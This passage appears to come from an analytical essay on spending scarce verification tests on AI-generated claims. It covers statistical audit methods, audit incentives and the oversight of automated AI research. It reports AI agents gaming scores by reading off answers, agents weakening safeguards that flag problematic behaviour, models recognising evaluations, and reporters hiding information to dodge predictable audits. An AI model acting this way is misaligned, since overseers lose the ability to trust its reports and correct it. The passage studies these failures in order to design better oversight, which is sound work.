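Suppose the judge approves 80% of the list. In a random sample of 100 claims, it approves 84, but only 74 hold up. Its approval rate in the sample is 10 percentage points too high, so we subtract 10 points from 80% and estimate that 70% of the list would hold up. The sample alone would have given an estimate of 74%. Using the judge improves the estimate because it approved a larger share of the sample than of the list, so the sample was probably a little better than the list.

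The margin of error depends on how often the judge is wrong. If it approved 12 claims that failed and rejected 2 that held up, the margin is about 7.1 points, compared with 8.6 for the tests alone. Reaching that margin without a judge would take about 146 tests. If it instead approved 20 claims that failed and rejected 10 that held up, the bias is still 10 points and the estimate is still 70%. But the margin grows to 10.6 points, so the overseer would have done better to use the tests alone.

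A later version of the method gives an unreliable judge less weight. With the best possible weight and a very long list, the share of tests saved is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the test results. The better judge has a correlation of about 0.61, which saves 37% of the tests. A correlation of 0.35, the highest that Bao and colleagues found between ready-made AI judges and scientists' ratings, would save only 12%.

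However, the laboratory has to estimate the weight from the same few tests. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that mistakes in the weight can add more error than the judge removes. For data that follow a bell curve, the judge helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of tests. This threshold is 0.10 for 100 tests and 0.24 for 20. Using the same tests to set the weight and calculate the interval can also make the interval too narrow. Splitting the tests in half avoids this, but with 20 tests it raises the required correlation to 0.35.

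Overseers who plan an audit around a judge should therefore be careful when deciding how many real tests to run. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for this number and warns that people who count predictions as real results will plan too few tests.

The judge's price also affects how many claims to test. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of judged claims to test:

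share to test = √((cost of a verdict / cost of a test) × E / (V − E))

For yes-or-no verdicts, E is the share that are wrong, and V is the variance of the test results, which is about 0.19 when tests confirm 74% of claims. If a verdict costs $1 and a test costs $1,000, a laboratory using the better judge, which is wrong 14% of the time, should test about 5% of the judged claims. A budget of $100,000 would pay for about 1,900 verdicts and 98 tests. If the judge is wrong more than about 19% of the time, using it saves no money under this method, and the laboratory should spend the whole budget on tests.

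Judges usually make more mistakes on some claims than on others. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, therefore test more of the claims the model is unsure about. They divide each correction by the claim's probability of being tested, so an error on a claim with a one-in-50 chance of being tested counts 50 times. In their experiments, the method could save over 80% of the tests that ordinary sampling needed.

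The gain depends on knowing where the judge is unreliable. Suppose 70% of 10,000 claims are true and the laboratory can run 200 tests. The judge is sure about 8,000 claims and gets 4% of them wrong. It is unsure about the other 2,000 and gets 40% of them wrong. The best probability of testing a claim is proportional to the square root of the judge's error rate in that claim's group.

| Method | Tests where the judge is sure | Tests where it is unsure | 95% margin, in percentage points |
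|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests, no judge | about 160 | about 40 | 6.4 |
| Random tests with the judge | about 160 | about 40 | 4.7 |
| More tests where the judge is unsure | 112 | 88 | 4.0 |
| The same, if the overseer believes the 4% is 0.1% | 33 | 167 | 5.8 |

In the last row, each error found among the "sure" claims counts as about 240 errors, so the estimate varies widely depending on whether the laboratory happens to find one. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) attributes this problem to extreme sampling probabilities. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address it by learning a smoother sampling rule from the model's uncertainty scores. A simpler safeguard is to give every claim a minimum chance of being tested.

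### When false claims pay

All of this assumes that the claims don't depend on whether anyone checks them. A company that sells AI-generated claims might change them in response to audits, and training could have a similar effect on an AI system that earns reward for accepted claims.

Suppose the company gains g from each accepted claim and loses F if an audit shows the claim to be false. With an audit probability of a, a claim that the company knows to be false brings it (1 − a)g − aF on average. That is zero when

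a = g / (g + F)

If the penalty for a caught lie is nine times the gain from an uncaught one, auditing 10% of claims reduces the expected gain from lying to zero. The overseer has to audit half of the claims if the penalty only equals the gain.

This audit rate doesn't deter guesses. A claim with a 50% chance of being true still earns the company g/2 on average, because the company breaks even on average when the claim is false. To remove the expected gain from claims that are true with probability p, the overseer has to divide the audit rate by 1 − p, which gives 20% for these guesses. Fallible tests also hurt honest companies. If the test wrongly fails 20% of true claims, auditing at the break-even rate reduces the average gain from a true claim by a fifth. Making audits rarer and penalties larger doesn't change that.

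Economists have studied this problem as costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) describes an investor who can learn a firm's profit only through an audit, paid for out of the firm's earnings. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract resembles a loan. The firm pays a fixed sum, and the investor audits only when the firm reports that it can't pay.

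Townsend then shows that auditing those reports at random can be better. Suppose the firm owes 60 and earns either 100 or 20. If it earns 100 and reports honestly, it keeps 40. If it instead claims to have earned 20, it hands over 20 and keeps 80, unless an audit exposes the lie and it loses everything. Auditing half of the low reports is enough to make lying no better than honesty, and it halves the average cost of auditing. Townsend assumes that audits never err.

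In this model, the only report that lets the firm avoid an audit obliges it to pay in full. Other rules make audits easier to avoid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked language models how much each part of a question had influenced their answers, then checked these reports by changing one part at a time. If checks go mainly to the parts that a model calls important, the model can avoid scrutiny by calling a part unimportant. Under that rule, a simulated reporter that maximized its score hid 37% of the influences. When 10% of the checks were assigned regardless of the report, about 98% of its reports were truthful.

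Auditing only claims labeled "high confidence" could create the same problem, so overseers should choose some claims to audit regardless of how the AI system labeled them. The real language models in the study followed the incentive reliably only when a table listed the payoffs. They responded much less when given only a description of the audit rule.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) considers companies that decide whether to seek a test. In its example, a drug trial costs $10 million, and 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones pass and are approved. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If 20 ineffective drugs then enter the same trial for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs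 would be ineffective.

They cap the reward at the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value. An e-value averages at most 1 when the claim is false, so a company can't expect to profit from a drug it knows to be useless. Bates and colleagues prove that only contracts of this form have that property. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach to trials that change as results arrive, and *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) extends it to developers who must also state in advance how large an effect they expect.

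AI-generated claims fit this model poorly in one respect, because submitting another claim takes almost no effort. Even a tiny chance of acceptance makes a bad claim worth submitting. A quota would help, since each bad claim would take a place that a better one could have had.

### What a penalty could mean for an AI system

A penalty for the company behind an AI system can be a refund or a lost contract, and the closest equivalent for the system itself is lower reward during training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of penalty on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. An imperfect reward model scored the answers, and a more accurate one audited a random share of them. Each audited answer got the more accurate score, minus a penalty if the first score had been much too high.

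In this experiment, frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones, although the formula above treats the two as interchangeable. Wang and colleagues varied the audit rate and the fine while keeping their product constant. When 20% of answers were audited during training, AI judges preferred the model's answers to its pre-training-run answers 71% of the time. When 2% were audited and fines were ten times as large, the figure was 67%, the same as with no audits. Part of the reason is that a few heavily fined answers dominated each training step when audits were rare. More frequent audits also put more accurate scores into training, though results from a version without fines suggest that this explains only part of the difference.

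The analogy with a company fails in several ways. Recording a penalty won't change how a deployed model with fixed weights behaves unless developers use the record in later training or tell the model about it. Many false claims are also mistakes that the system doesn't detect, so a penalty can't deter them. Penalties in training can still make such mistakes rarer, but they may do so by teaching the model to pass the test rather than to be right, or to avoid risky claims. If the overseer tested every claim and the penalty for a false claim were nine times the gain from a true one, submitting a claim would be worthwhile only if it were at least 90% likely to be true, and many of the most valuable hypotheses are far less certain than that.

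### Why audits should be unpredictable

A predictable check creates a reason to do well only when the check is due. For example, some air pollution monitors under the US Clean Air Act operate only once every six days, on a published schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that air quality near these monitors is significantly worse on days when they are off. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General (2025) examined the same risk and found that soot rose by about 9% when monitors on a three-day schedule were off, according to Oil and Gas Watch. The office found no proof of deliberate wrongdoing at any particular site.

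A similar gap can arise even if the AI system doesn't plan it. If training rewards accuracy only on the kinds of claims that the laboratory always tests, accuracy on other kinds may not improve. Overseers can reduce the problem by drawing the sample after the claims are final and making every kind of claim eligible for selection.

### Dividing tests between audits and promising claims

The US Internal Revenue Service faces the same choice on a large scale. It audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, stratified by income and other features, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It separately audits suspicious-looking returns to collect money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) uses audit data from 2006 to 2014 to simulate combining the two kinds of audit, with 600 audits a year.

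| How the simulation chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Typical spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Mixed, favoring money | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Mixed, favoring precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

The mixed methods may automatically select a few of the top-ranked returns. They draw the rest at random, giving more suspicious-looking returns a higher chance of selection, and weight the results to account for those chances. Audits chosen this way found 93% to 95% as much money as the first method, with nearly all the bias removed. But any single estimate was much less precise than one from a purely random sample. A laboratory that copies this approach will probably have to combine several batches before the estimate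 is useful.

In the earlier example, 64% of claims that passed the filter were true, compared with 10% of all claims. If the laboratory moved 10 of the 100 tests in each batch from filtered claims to random ones, it would therefore confirm about five fewer claims per batch. After ten batches it would have 100 random tests, enough to estimate the base rate to within about six percentage points.

Whether a random audit is worthwhile depends on what the overseer does with the untested claims. If the overseer discards them all, an audit can mainly show whether the filter is rejecting too many true ones. If the overseer acts on them, an audit can be worth more than the same number of tests on promising claims. Suppose the overseer plans to act on 1,000 untested claims, again with a gain of 10 for each true one and a loss of 30 for each false one. There is a 90% chance that the source is right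 80% of the time, making the list worth 2,000, and a 10% chance that it is right only 60% of the time, making the list worth −6,000. Auditing 50 claims, and abandoning the list if 34 or fewer hold up, has a value of information of about 490. Testing 50 claims without learning anything about the rest is worth at most 7.5 per claim, or 375 in total.

### Checking again when the model changes

Old audit results, like the calibration set for conformal selection, can mislead once the model, prompt or field of research changes. Replacing the judge can also make them misleading, because the new judge will have a different bias to correct.

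The size of the new audit depends on how small a decline the overseer needs to notice. Detecting a drop in reliability from 80% to 60% with 80% probability requires testing about 80 claims from each model. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% requires testing about 1,100 claims from each, which few laboratories could afford.

Ten random tests are usually enough to detect a large drop in a model's reliability, but they often miss a smaller one. Suppose the overseer stops relying on a new model when five or fewer of ten claims hold up. The overseer would then wrongly drop a model that is still right 80% of the time in only 3% of cases, but would catch a model that has fallen to 60% in 37% of cases and one that has fallen to 40% in 83%. AI companies may also update a model without telling its users, so running a few random tests in every batch is safer than waiting for an announced change.

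## What carries over to overseeing automated research

AI agents now run machine-learning experiments, change the code that trains new models and write up what they find, often faster than people can read the results. An overseer at an AI company therefore faces much the same choice as a laboratory with 1,000 claims and 100 tests. The case for borrowing the laboratory's methods rests on four premises:

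1. A test can settle each claim at some price.
2. Tested and untested claims fail alike, so the results of some tests are a guide to the rest.
3. A false claim that nobody catches does limited harm.
4. The overseer can trust the test's verdict.

The table gives a rough judgment of how well each premise holds in three kinds of research.

| Premise | Drug screening | Repeatable machine-learning experiments | Conceptual or safety research without an agreed test |
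|---|---|---|---|
| A test can settle the claim | Usually, if the claim is narrow | Usually, except for the largest training runs | Seldom |
| Tested and untested claims fail alike | Yes, in a random sample from one batch | Yes, until the model or the tasks change | Doubtful |
| An undetected error does limited harm | Usually | Usually, unless much other work builds on it | Not if the claim is that a system is safe |
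| The verdict is trustworthy | After a second, different assay | If the agent can't influence the test | Only as far as the judges are |

### How much research agents do, and how reliably

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

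| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. An overall rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks. It would be 52% with an even split between these two and 68% with four monitoring tasks for every coding task. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so the rise since March isn't a clean measure of ability. An agent can also finish a task and still reach a false conclusion.

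Automated research produces a large volume of work. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, by DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, cites OpenAI's estimate that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced after being given about 4,000 open problems. Many came with proofs in Lean, but those without a formal proof may contain errors.

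In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measure how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. They define a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. On tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, and this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Open-ended work is harder to judge. METR (2026) found in June that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no earlier public model had solved, but made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task.

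Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The task was to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher, and a method's score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that it closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents closed 97% after another five days. But the agents' best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in its production training. Some agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, such as running code to read off the right answers.

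### Can a test settle the claim?

A laboratory can spend a few dollars to measure whether a molecule binds its target. It can't cheaply learn whether the molecule will help patients, but a series of narrower tests connects the two claims. Machine-learning experiments are often easier to check. If an agent claims that a training method raises a score by two points, someone else can rerun the code with different random seeds. The largest training runs are an exception, since no company can afford to repeat one to check a single claim. The overseer has to use smaller runs, whose results may not hold at full scale.

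A rerun also confirms only that the number can be reproduced, so it won't reveal that the agent chose a poor measure of success, as Mythos 5 did.

Some safety claims are testable, such as "this monitor catches 90% of the sabotage attempts we planted." Others are not, such as "this model would not try to take control if it could succeed," because a decisive test would require giving the model a real opportunity to take control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or just taught it to pass.

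Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) builds on a similar distinction. Empirical alignment research produces experiments that people can check in familiar ways, while conceptual research produces arguments whose quality people disagree about, such as arguments about how a system would behave in situations nobody can safely create. Carlsmith sees evaluation as a central difficulty even when the AI systems are not scheming (deliberately deceiving people to gain power). He suggests automating the empirical work first, then using it to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual work, including by studying how an AI system reached its answer. He thinks this could succeed, but that success is far from certain.

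*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that well-meaning agents could still produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, because alignment research contains many tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Someone could also combine correct results into an overconfident conclusion. Human researchers face the same difficulty and still make progress, but they produce far fewer arguments, and their mistakes are probably more varied than those of many copies of one model.

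Splitting a claim into parts may help. *Recursive Oversight Decomposition* notes that existing oversight schemes suit verifiable tasks rather than open-ended scientific claims, and proposes explicit criteria for whether the parts of an argument are complete. An overseer could then test some parts directly, but would still have to judge whether anything important is missing.

### Do untested claims fail in the same way?

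A random sample fairly represents only the batch it was drawn from, whether the batch contains molecules or machine-learning results. OpenAI's estimated success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so an audit from March would have been badly out of date by October. Reliability can also fall if researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve.

In conceptual research, the claims that experiments can settle are not a random sample of all claims, so a high pass rate among them is weak evidence about the rest. Human review can make the problem worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 arguments are wrong, and reviewers can see the error in 80 of them. If developers keep only the arguments that reviewers approve, or train the agent until it stops making errors they can see, 20 wrong arguments remain, and a random audit by the same reviewers would find no errors.

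A model, unlike a molecule, may also recognize a test and behave differently during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. Drawing cases at random doesn't solve this problem unless the checks look like ordinary work to the model.

### How much harm can one false claim do?

A false hit in drug screening usually wastes money until a later test catches it. A false machine-learning result may waste a training run, but it can also spread to work that builds on it. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, warns that verification becomes more important once one laboratory's agents use another laboratory's results. Within an AI company, a mistake in a data filter could affect the next model and every agent built on it. Faster development leaves less time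 to catch such a mistake, and Anthropic is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year, according to ABC News (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

False claims about safety can do much more damage. A list of 20 claims with a 5% FDR contains about one false claim on average. That is tolerable for research leads, but not if the false claim is that a dangerous model is safe to release. If acting on a false claim loses 10,000 times what acting on a true one gains, the overseer needs to be more than 99.99% sure the claim is true before acting on it. By the rule of three, supporting that much confidence in a source would take about 30,000 random tests without a failure. Nobody can run 30,000 independent tests of whether a company's models are safe, so the overseer also has to reduce the possible harm, for example by limiting what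 a new model can access.

### Who controls the test?

Research agents often write the code that tests their own claims, whereas a compound can interfere with an assay but can't rewrite it. *What Happens When Science Becomes Faster Than Peer Review?* describes an evaluation of two open-source automated research systems. The evaluators found misused metrics, results selected after the fact, and data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training.

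Agents can also change the safeguards around them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes. For repeatable experiments, the overseer can use the same remedy as for p-hacking and run the final code on data the agent has never been able to access. This protects the measurement from tampering but doesn't ensure that it addresses the right question.

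Safety arguments often have no such measurement. To support its claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, Anthropic combines four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of the actual training, and direct assessment of the models. Their combined strength depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the chance of such misalignment is 20% before considering the evidence, and each line is four times as likely to look reassuring if the model is fine as if it isn't. Four independent lines reduce the chance to about 0.1%. If they all share one weakness, such as a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, they count as only one line and the chance is still about 6%. Anthropic's report also includes a review by Claude, which could share the weaknesses of the models under assessment.

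Outside reviewers can catch errors that a company misses. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the automation of research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence from after the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer.

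In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which matters because limited abilities will provide less reassurance as models improve.

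The October review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR had much more access for its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take much of that judgment on trust.

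Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have social ties to AI companies, the organization is too small for the job, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The published disagreements are some evidence that METR doesn't just approve whatever it receives. They don't answer the objection about authority, since a reviewer with no power to delay a release can only inform the people who decide. An overseer who wants an outside check to work should let the reviewer choose what to examine and agree in advance on what happens if the review is unfavorable.

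### Triage, cascades and markets

*The Verification Bottleneck*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, calls its mix of prediction markets and statistical checks "epistemic triage". It also proposes "verification cascades", which give each claim a status based on how deeply someone has checked it and set explicit conditions for changing that status. For example, an agent's result might start as provisional, then move up after an independent rerun and again after a different experiment supports it.

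Triage directs checks toward claims that look doubtful or strange, so it can miss a false claim that looks ordinary. A few random checks could catch some of these and would also show whether the triage is working. In a cascade, the number of levels a claim has passed is a poor measure of its reliability. Three reviews by similar models may repeat one mistake, just as repeating an assay leaves its systematic errors in place. The overseer should therefore define each level by the kind of error it rules out. A claim should also move down a level if a result it depends on turns out to be false, which requires a record of which claims depend on which results.

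Keeping such records is easier if agents produce them as they work. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends making workflows observable by default, partly because nobody can meaningfully question an AI contributor or hold it accountable later. A long log is useful only if somebody reads it, so these records make checking easier but don't replace it.

**Staged validation.** In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend testing ideas first by computer, then in small studies and only later at full scale. This resembles hit confirmation, and for machine learning it could mean testing a method on a small model before a large one. The first stage can reject ideas that would have worked, or pass ideas that succeed only because of flaws in the test. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents are particularly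 good at finding ways to pass a simulation without achieving the real goal, and say that triage has to balance the loss of promising leads against wasted experiments. Sending a few rejected ideas to the next stage would show how often the first stage is wrong.

**Markets for scarce experiments.** The same paper proposes a market with four steps:

1. An agent records its idea and experimental plan in a ledger that nobody can alter, to establish who had the idea.
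2. Independent AI critics stake computing credits on whether the idea is sound and practical.
3. The agent sells rights in the idea to a laboratory that can test it.
4. If the test succeeds, the agent automatically receives a share of the proceeds.

The market depends on a trustworthy report that the test succeeded, and getting one is known as the oracle problem. Someone could fabricate the data to collect a payment. One party could also create many agents to push up the price of its own idea. Tomašev and colleagues suggest verified identities, stakes that dishonest participants would lose, and instruments that cryptographically sign their raw measurements.

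A signed measurement shows that an instrument recorded something, but not that the sample was right or that the result supports the claim. This oracle problem is less serious for machine-learning experiments, because the buyer can often rerun the code. Copies of the same model acting as critics are a bigger worry, since they may all stake credits on the same mistake.

A market would also tend to neglect tests that nobody profits from, such as one that could show a company's main product is unsafe. Tomašev and colleagues want to pay for negative results too, but point out that this could encourage people to produce worthless failures for the money. DeBardeleben's simpler safeguard is to reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind a whole research program, since every project may look sensible by itself while all of them share the same mistaken assumption.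 An AI company could adopt that rule without creating a market.

### More tests or better choices?

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* puts more emphasis on building capacity. The company urges governments to fund automated laboratories and to open public research facilities to people testing computational predictions. It cites a $100 million US National Science Foundation investment in a network of shared facilities.

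Whether testing capacity matters more than selection depends on how good the selection already is. Suppose 64% of tested claims hold up, as with the earlier filter, and good candidates are plentiful. A perfect filter would raise the yield of 100 tests from 64 confirmed claims to 100, while doubling the number of tests would raise it to 128. If only 10% of tested claims hold up, a perfect filter would raise the yield from 10 to 100, while doubling the tests would raise it only to 20. Once more than half of tested claims hold up, doubling capacity yields more confirmed claims than any improvement in selection could.

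This stops being true when good candidates run out. In the original batch of 1,000 claims, only 125 passed the filter, so 200 tests would confirm about 82 claims instead of 128. A second laboratory may also cost far more than a better filter.

A third option is to reduce the work each check takes. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that validity often takes a lot of work to check because papers compress many steps of reasoning into a story. It recommends redesigning what researchers submit. Suppose an agent submitted each result with runnable code, the data and a list of claims linked to evidence. If this halved the time per check, the overseer could run twice as many checks with the same staff.

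Capable agents might make both selection and checking cheap, which would remove much of the problem. DeBardeleben replies that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, or the authority to accept a risk. This reply is strong for biology but weaker for machine-learning experiments, where agents can often make the measurement themselves and the limits are computing power and trust in the agents doing the checking. For conceptual safety research, spending more on existing tests would help little, and the money would probably do more good if spent on finding better ones.

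### Dividing 100 checks among 1,000 results

Suppose that in one week, agents at an AI company produce 1,000 results that remain after a program reruns all the code and rejects anything that crashes. The overseer can fully check 100 of them. Each check takes an engineer a day in an environment the original agent can't reach. For now, assume that these checks never err and that without them the overseer would rely on every result.

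- Forty results have high consequences, such as a claim that a monitor catches sabotage. Each has a 10% chance of being false, and relying on a false one loses 100. A check is therefore worth 10.
- Another 100 results each support four others on average. Each has a 10% chance of being false, and a false one spoils five results at a loss of 5 each. A check is worth 2.5.
- The other 860 are ordinary. Relying on a true one gains 1, and relying on a false one loses 5. Nobody has audited this group recently. The overseer sees an 80% chance that 5% of them are false and a 20% chance that 30% are.

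Checking a single ordinary result for an error is worth only 0.5 on average, but checking a random sample can show whether to rely on the whole group. Relying on all 860 results gains about 600 if 5% are false, but loses about 690 if 30% are false. The overseer can check 20 results at random and set the group aside if four or more fail. This rule rejects the group 89% of the time when 30% of results are false, and less than 2% of the time when 5% are false.

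| Use of the checks | Value per check | Checks assigned |
|---|---|---|
| High-consequence results | 10 | 40 |
| First ten random checks | about 8 | 10 |
| Next ten random checks | about 3.6 | 10 |
| Results that others depend on | 2.5 on average | 40 |
| A third ten random checks | about 1 | 0 |

The best split is therefore 40 checks for high-consequence results, 40 for results that other results depend on, and 20 for a random sample. It is worth about 615, compared with 550 if the overseer dropped the random sample and checked 20 more results that others depend on. The second 40 checks should go to the results that the most other work depends on. The random checks should come first, because a high failure rate would be a reason to stop and investigate the agents before using the other checks.

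The stakes are invented, and different ones would change the split:

- *A recent audit was reassuring.* If the chance of a 30% error rate is only 2%, all 20 random checks together are worth about 9. Most of them should move to results that others depend on, with a few kept each week in case the model changes.
- *There are more high-consequence results.* With 150 of them, this week's arithmetic would assign all 100 checks to that group and still leave 50 unchecked. The overseer should postpone some of the decisions or find more engineers, and still run a few random checks, since the benefit of knowing the source's reliability lasts longer than a week.
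- *The checks can miss errors.* If a check misses 20% of false results, a second and different check of a high-consequence result is worth about 1.7, slightly less than the 2 from a first check of a supporting result. If a false high-consequence result would lose 200 instead of 100, the second check should take priority.
- *The agents can influence which results get checked.* People should then decide which results count as high-consequence, and more checks should be random. An agent that labels its own work "ordinary" could otherwise avoid scrutiny.

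Some results may not belong in this calculation. If an agent argues that a new model would never resist being shut down, an engineer with a day to check the argument can find mistakes in it but can't establish that its conclusion is true. Even if the engineer finds no mistakes, the overseer should record the claim as unverified and avoid any decision that would be disastrous if it were false.
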